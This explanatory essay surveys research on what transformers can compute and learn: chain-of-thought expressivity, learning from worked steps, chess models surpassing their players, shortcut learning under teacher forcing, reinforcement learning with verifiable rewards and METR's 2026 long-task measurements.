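Some tasks look sequential even though order doesn't matter. The best predictor of the two coins needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails, and attention can count both at once. Other tasks depend on order. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Instruction A moves the cups in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to positions 2, 3, 1, 5 and 4, respectively. Instruction B swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4. After A and then B, the ball is in position 4, but after B and then A it is in position 2, so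 counting the instructions is not enough to locate it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. The proofs assume that numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where each gate can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. It includes multiplying large numbers, but most complexity theorists believe that it excludes tracking five cups through arbitrary rearrangements.

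Nobody has proved this exclusion. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. The limit also applies to networks of fixed depth with inputs of unlimited length. A network could merge each pair of neighbouring instructions into a single rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so a deep network could in principle track the cups through a long list in one pass. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

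### Writing down intermediate results

With a chain of thought, the model can write the ball's position after each instruction. For A, B, A, B it writes 2, 4, 5, 5. Each new position depends only on the last one written and the next instruction. The position written in one pass enters the next pass at the first layer, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens. It writes one gate's output at a time. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward layer combines them. Suppose the first gate computes NOT $x_1$ and the second computes the AND of that result and $x_2$. If $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1, the transformer writes 1 for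 the first gate and then 1 for the second.

Merrill and Sabharwal show how much the number of written tokens matters for an input of length $n$:

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with very little memory (proportional to $\log n$) |
| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cups |
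| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows rely on simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose head reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up all past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there and looks up what the machine wrote. This construction uses an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if they can write as many tokens as they need.

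Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose long lists of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, but the networks learned the task well when they could write out the steps. Because the written steps also gave the networks more information during training, the researchers trained others to output the partial results without being able to read them back, and these did much worse. The advantage therefore came from feeding results back in. This also explains why, in an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

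Some networks can also add sequential steps without writing text, by applying the same layers repeatedly before they output a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) calls this approach latent thought.

### Learning from text that shows its working

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) studies learning in a predictor much simpler than a transformer. This predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the context's entries and picks the token with the highest score. Malach proves that this linear predictor can learn to approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable training set, which must include the intermediate steps of the calculation.

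XOR, which is 1 exactly when two bits $a$ and $b$ differ, shows why the steps help. A predictor can't compute XOR by comparing a single weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, but it can do so in two steps. It first writes $c = 1$ if $a + b$ is at least 1.5, and $c = 0$ otherwise. It then writes 1 if $a + b - 2c$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Each step uses only a weighted sum and a threshold, but together they compute XOR because choosing the token $c$ applies a nonlinear operation between the two sums.

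Intermediate steps can also make a hard learning problem easy. Suppose a model must learn to tell whether an unknown subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones. Common gradient-based methods that see only inputs and answers need around $2^n$ steps to learn this, or about a billion for 30 bits. With roughly $\log n$ intermediate tokens in the training text, the linear predictor learns it efficiently.

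Malach also trained a feed-forward network with no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that spelled out every step of the calculation. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, the same as a seven-billion-parameter transformer fine-tuned for arithmetic. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on suitable text rather than from their architecture. But a small transformer trained on the same text got only 72% of digits right, so the choice of network still mattered. The theorem also requires someone to supply the steps in the training data, which is difficult because most human writing leaves many of them out.

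### Chaining facts that never appear together

A model may be able to learn to chain inferences even if its training text contains no worked reasoning. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but probably doesn't describe the city's climate, which is covered on the page about Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has often seen instead of one it has hardly ever seen.

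If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose all three variables are 0 or 1, and each value of $A$ is equally common. $B$ matches $A$ 90% of the time, and $C$ is 1 with probability 0.8 when $B$ is 1 and 0.1 when $B$ is 0. If $A$ is 1, the probability that $C$ is 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model whose training data never included $A$ and $C$ together may instead give the overall probability that $C$ is 1, which is 0.45.

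Prystawski and colleagues tested this with ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that influenced one another. Every training text listed the values of a few variables from the same neighbourhood, and some strongly related pairs never appeared together. The trained transformers estimated the probabilities for those pairs, either directly or after generating values for other variables that they selected. Generating other variables first made the estimates much more accurate.

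Several controls support the explanation. Writing out irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. Neither did a chain of thought when the training texts grouped variables that had little influence on one another, because the model then had no reliable steps to combine. When the texts listed nearly all variables at once, writing intermediate values made little difference. Local texts also reduced the amount of training needed. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much to do equally well, even though its texts showed the relevant pairs together.

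The researchers averaged ten generated chains for each estimate. A single chain fixes one value of the intermediate variable, so in the example above it would give $C$ a probability of 0.8 or 0.1, but never 0.73. Averaging many chains approximates the sum over $B$, just as the posterior predictive averages over a hidden variable. One chain of thought is only one sample from the possible explanations, so its final answer can seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

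These worlds are far simpler than human writing, where useful steps often involve abstract ideas. Models can also make some two-step inferences within one pass, as Haiku did when it inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas.

### Playing better than the players

Systems trained to imitate people can surpass them in at least one measurable case, contrary to Patel's suggestion to Sutskever that they never could. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games between people rated below a set maximum. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when they almost always picked their most probable move.

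A model that imitates several people can cancel out their individual mistakes. Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A model that learns the average of the three gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. Sampling from this distribution gives the best move 40% of the time, the same as each player. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 57%. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote and picks the best move almost 100% of the time.

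Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can never outperform the best of its sources. Lowering the temperature helps only if the sources make different mistakes. If all three players made the same mistake 60% of the time, the vote would choose it every time. Consistent with this, a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform its sources, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

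Voting can only choose among moves that people already make fairly often. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it skill denoising, one of three ways a model can outperform the people who produced its training data. The other two are skill selection and skill generalization, and the paper tests how the diversity of the training data affects them, using simulated experts who each know part of a larger set of facts.

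### Do small errors ruin long answers?

A common objection to generating text one token at a time is that errors accumulate. If each token is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that all $T$ tokens are right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With 99.9% accuracy per token, 1,000 tokens are all correct only 37% of the time, and 10,000 tokens almost never are.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that there is only one acceptable text and that the model never recovers from a mistake. But a proof or program can usually take many forms, and a model can notice a mistake and correct it. If it repairs nine out of ten errors before they affect the answer, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.01% per token, and the chance of success over 1,000 tokens rises to 90%. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the chance is 99%.

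Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that the objection concerns how a model uses what it has learned. If its next-token predictions are accurate, a separate program could check its output and make it go back after an error. They see a deeper problem when training never produces accurate predictions.

### Shortcuts from correct prefixes

Teacher forcing means giving a model the correct earlier tokens during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a star-shaped path-finding task to show how this can lead a model to learn the wrong thing. Teoh and colleagues later largely solved the task with next-latent prediction.

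Suppose the arms of the star are 7–3–9 and 7–5–2. The context lists the connections in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 2. The correct answer is "7, 5, 2". Given "7, 5", the model can find 2 by looking up the connection that begins with 5. An induction head can do this without using the goal. On longer arms, the same rule predicts every node except the first one after the centre.

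That first choice requires tracing the path back from the goal. The loss on later tokens can train a network to compute useful features in advance, but here it no longer does so because the model already predicts those tokens with the simple rule. The remaining training signal comes from a single token and gives no credit for a partly correct method. If tracing back takes five steps and the network could learn ten different operations for each, only one of 100,000 combinations works.

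Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba models on 200,000 examples of this task. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random. When the researchers placed them on a random arm, they nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same failure. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that once a network has learned the shortcut, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning to tell whether an unknown set of bits contains an odd number of ones.

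Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. The first made the model write the path backwards from the goal, so each step became a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The second replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with an uninformative symbol, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but the task was often too hard for them to learn at all.

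*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several future tokens solve the task. It also tests a tree-shaped version in which the earlier nodes don't reveal the next one. On this version, models trained on ordinary next-token prediction begin to learn to plan, but models trained to predict several tokens still do better.

A predictor that minimized the next-token loss would choose the right arm, so the failure is that training doesn't find such a predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their result doesn't contradict Malach's, because their training text never shows the reasoning before the answer. If each answer began with the path traced back from the goal, ordinary next-token training should succeed. Much human writing also presents a conclusion before, or without, the work that led to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest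 that a model trained on novels might similarly learn to write resolutions that follow from the plot without learning to plan the plot around them. This is a conjecture, and some models choose rhymes in advance, which shows that models can learn at least some planning from ordinary text.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Post-training can supply what the text leaves out. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates solutions to problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in successful solutions more likely. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) explains that pretraining makes a token more likely because it came next in existing text, while this method does so because the token was part of an attempt that earned a high reward.

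Developers often limit how far the new model can move from the old one. If they maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model's distribution $\pi_0$, the ideal result for a problem $x$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for solution $y$. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives this formula and notes that it has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model acts as the prior, and the reward takes the place of evidence. Practical training methods only approximate it.

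Suppose correct solutions get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, the ideal new model solves it 75% of the time. If the base model's chance is one in a billion, the new chance is about one in seven million. In practice even this gain is unlikely, because the model would almost never produce a correct solution to learn from.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only amplifies existing ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models already check their work and backtrack, and that models trained to reason mainly learn when to do so. Another study it cites recovered much of the improvement by starting the base model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3. Based on its own tests with one base model and hard competition problems, the paper concludes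 that reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make".

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning produces chains of reasoning the base model did not have, by improving simple steps that the base model can sometimes do. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% raises the success rate to about 60%.

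Measuring success over repeated attempts helps to separate the two views. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 75%, the improvement is large for one attempt but small for 100, which looks like amplification. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* cites experiments on artificial tasks in which success over many attempts also rose substantially, which is harder to explain as amplification. But softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a base model could in principle write any solution. The disagreement is therefore partly about how rare a solution must be before we call it new. The ten-step example fits both descriptions, since the model could already perform every step but produced the complete solution too rarely to be useful.

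### Long tasks in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and were becoming too easy for models. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025.

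This is strong evidence against the simple argument that errors compound. If 0.1% of tokens contained a mistake that the model could never repair, its chance of success would fall to 50% at about 690 tokens. Tasks that take a skilled person days require much longer outputs, so models that complete them must make far fewer mistakes, repair most of them, or both.

In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of combined agent time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Averaging out people's errors cannot explain this result, because nobody had published a proof to imitate.

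These achievements don't show what next-token prediction can do alone. The models had extensive post-training and wrote long chains of thought, and large numbers of them worked on the proof. A proof checker also rejects invalid arguments however they arose, so a system can succeed even if most of its attempts fail.

The pattern of progress also suggests that reinforcement learning contributed a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. A fourth measure, which tests models without external tools, did not clearly speed up, although there was little earlier data to compare it with. To isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give base models the same tasks, number of attempts and checker.
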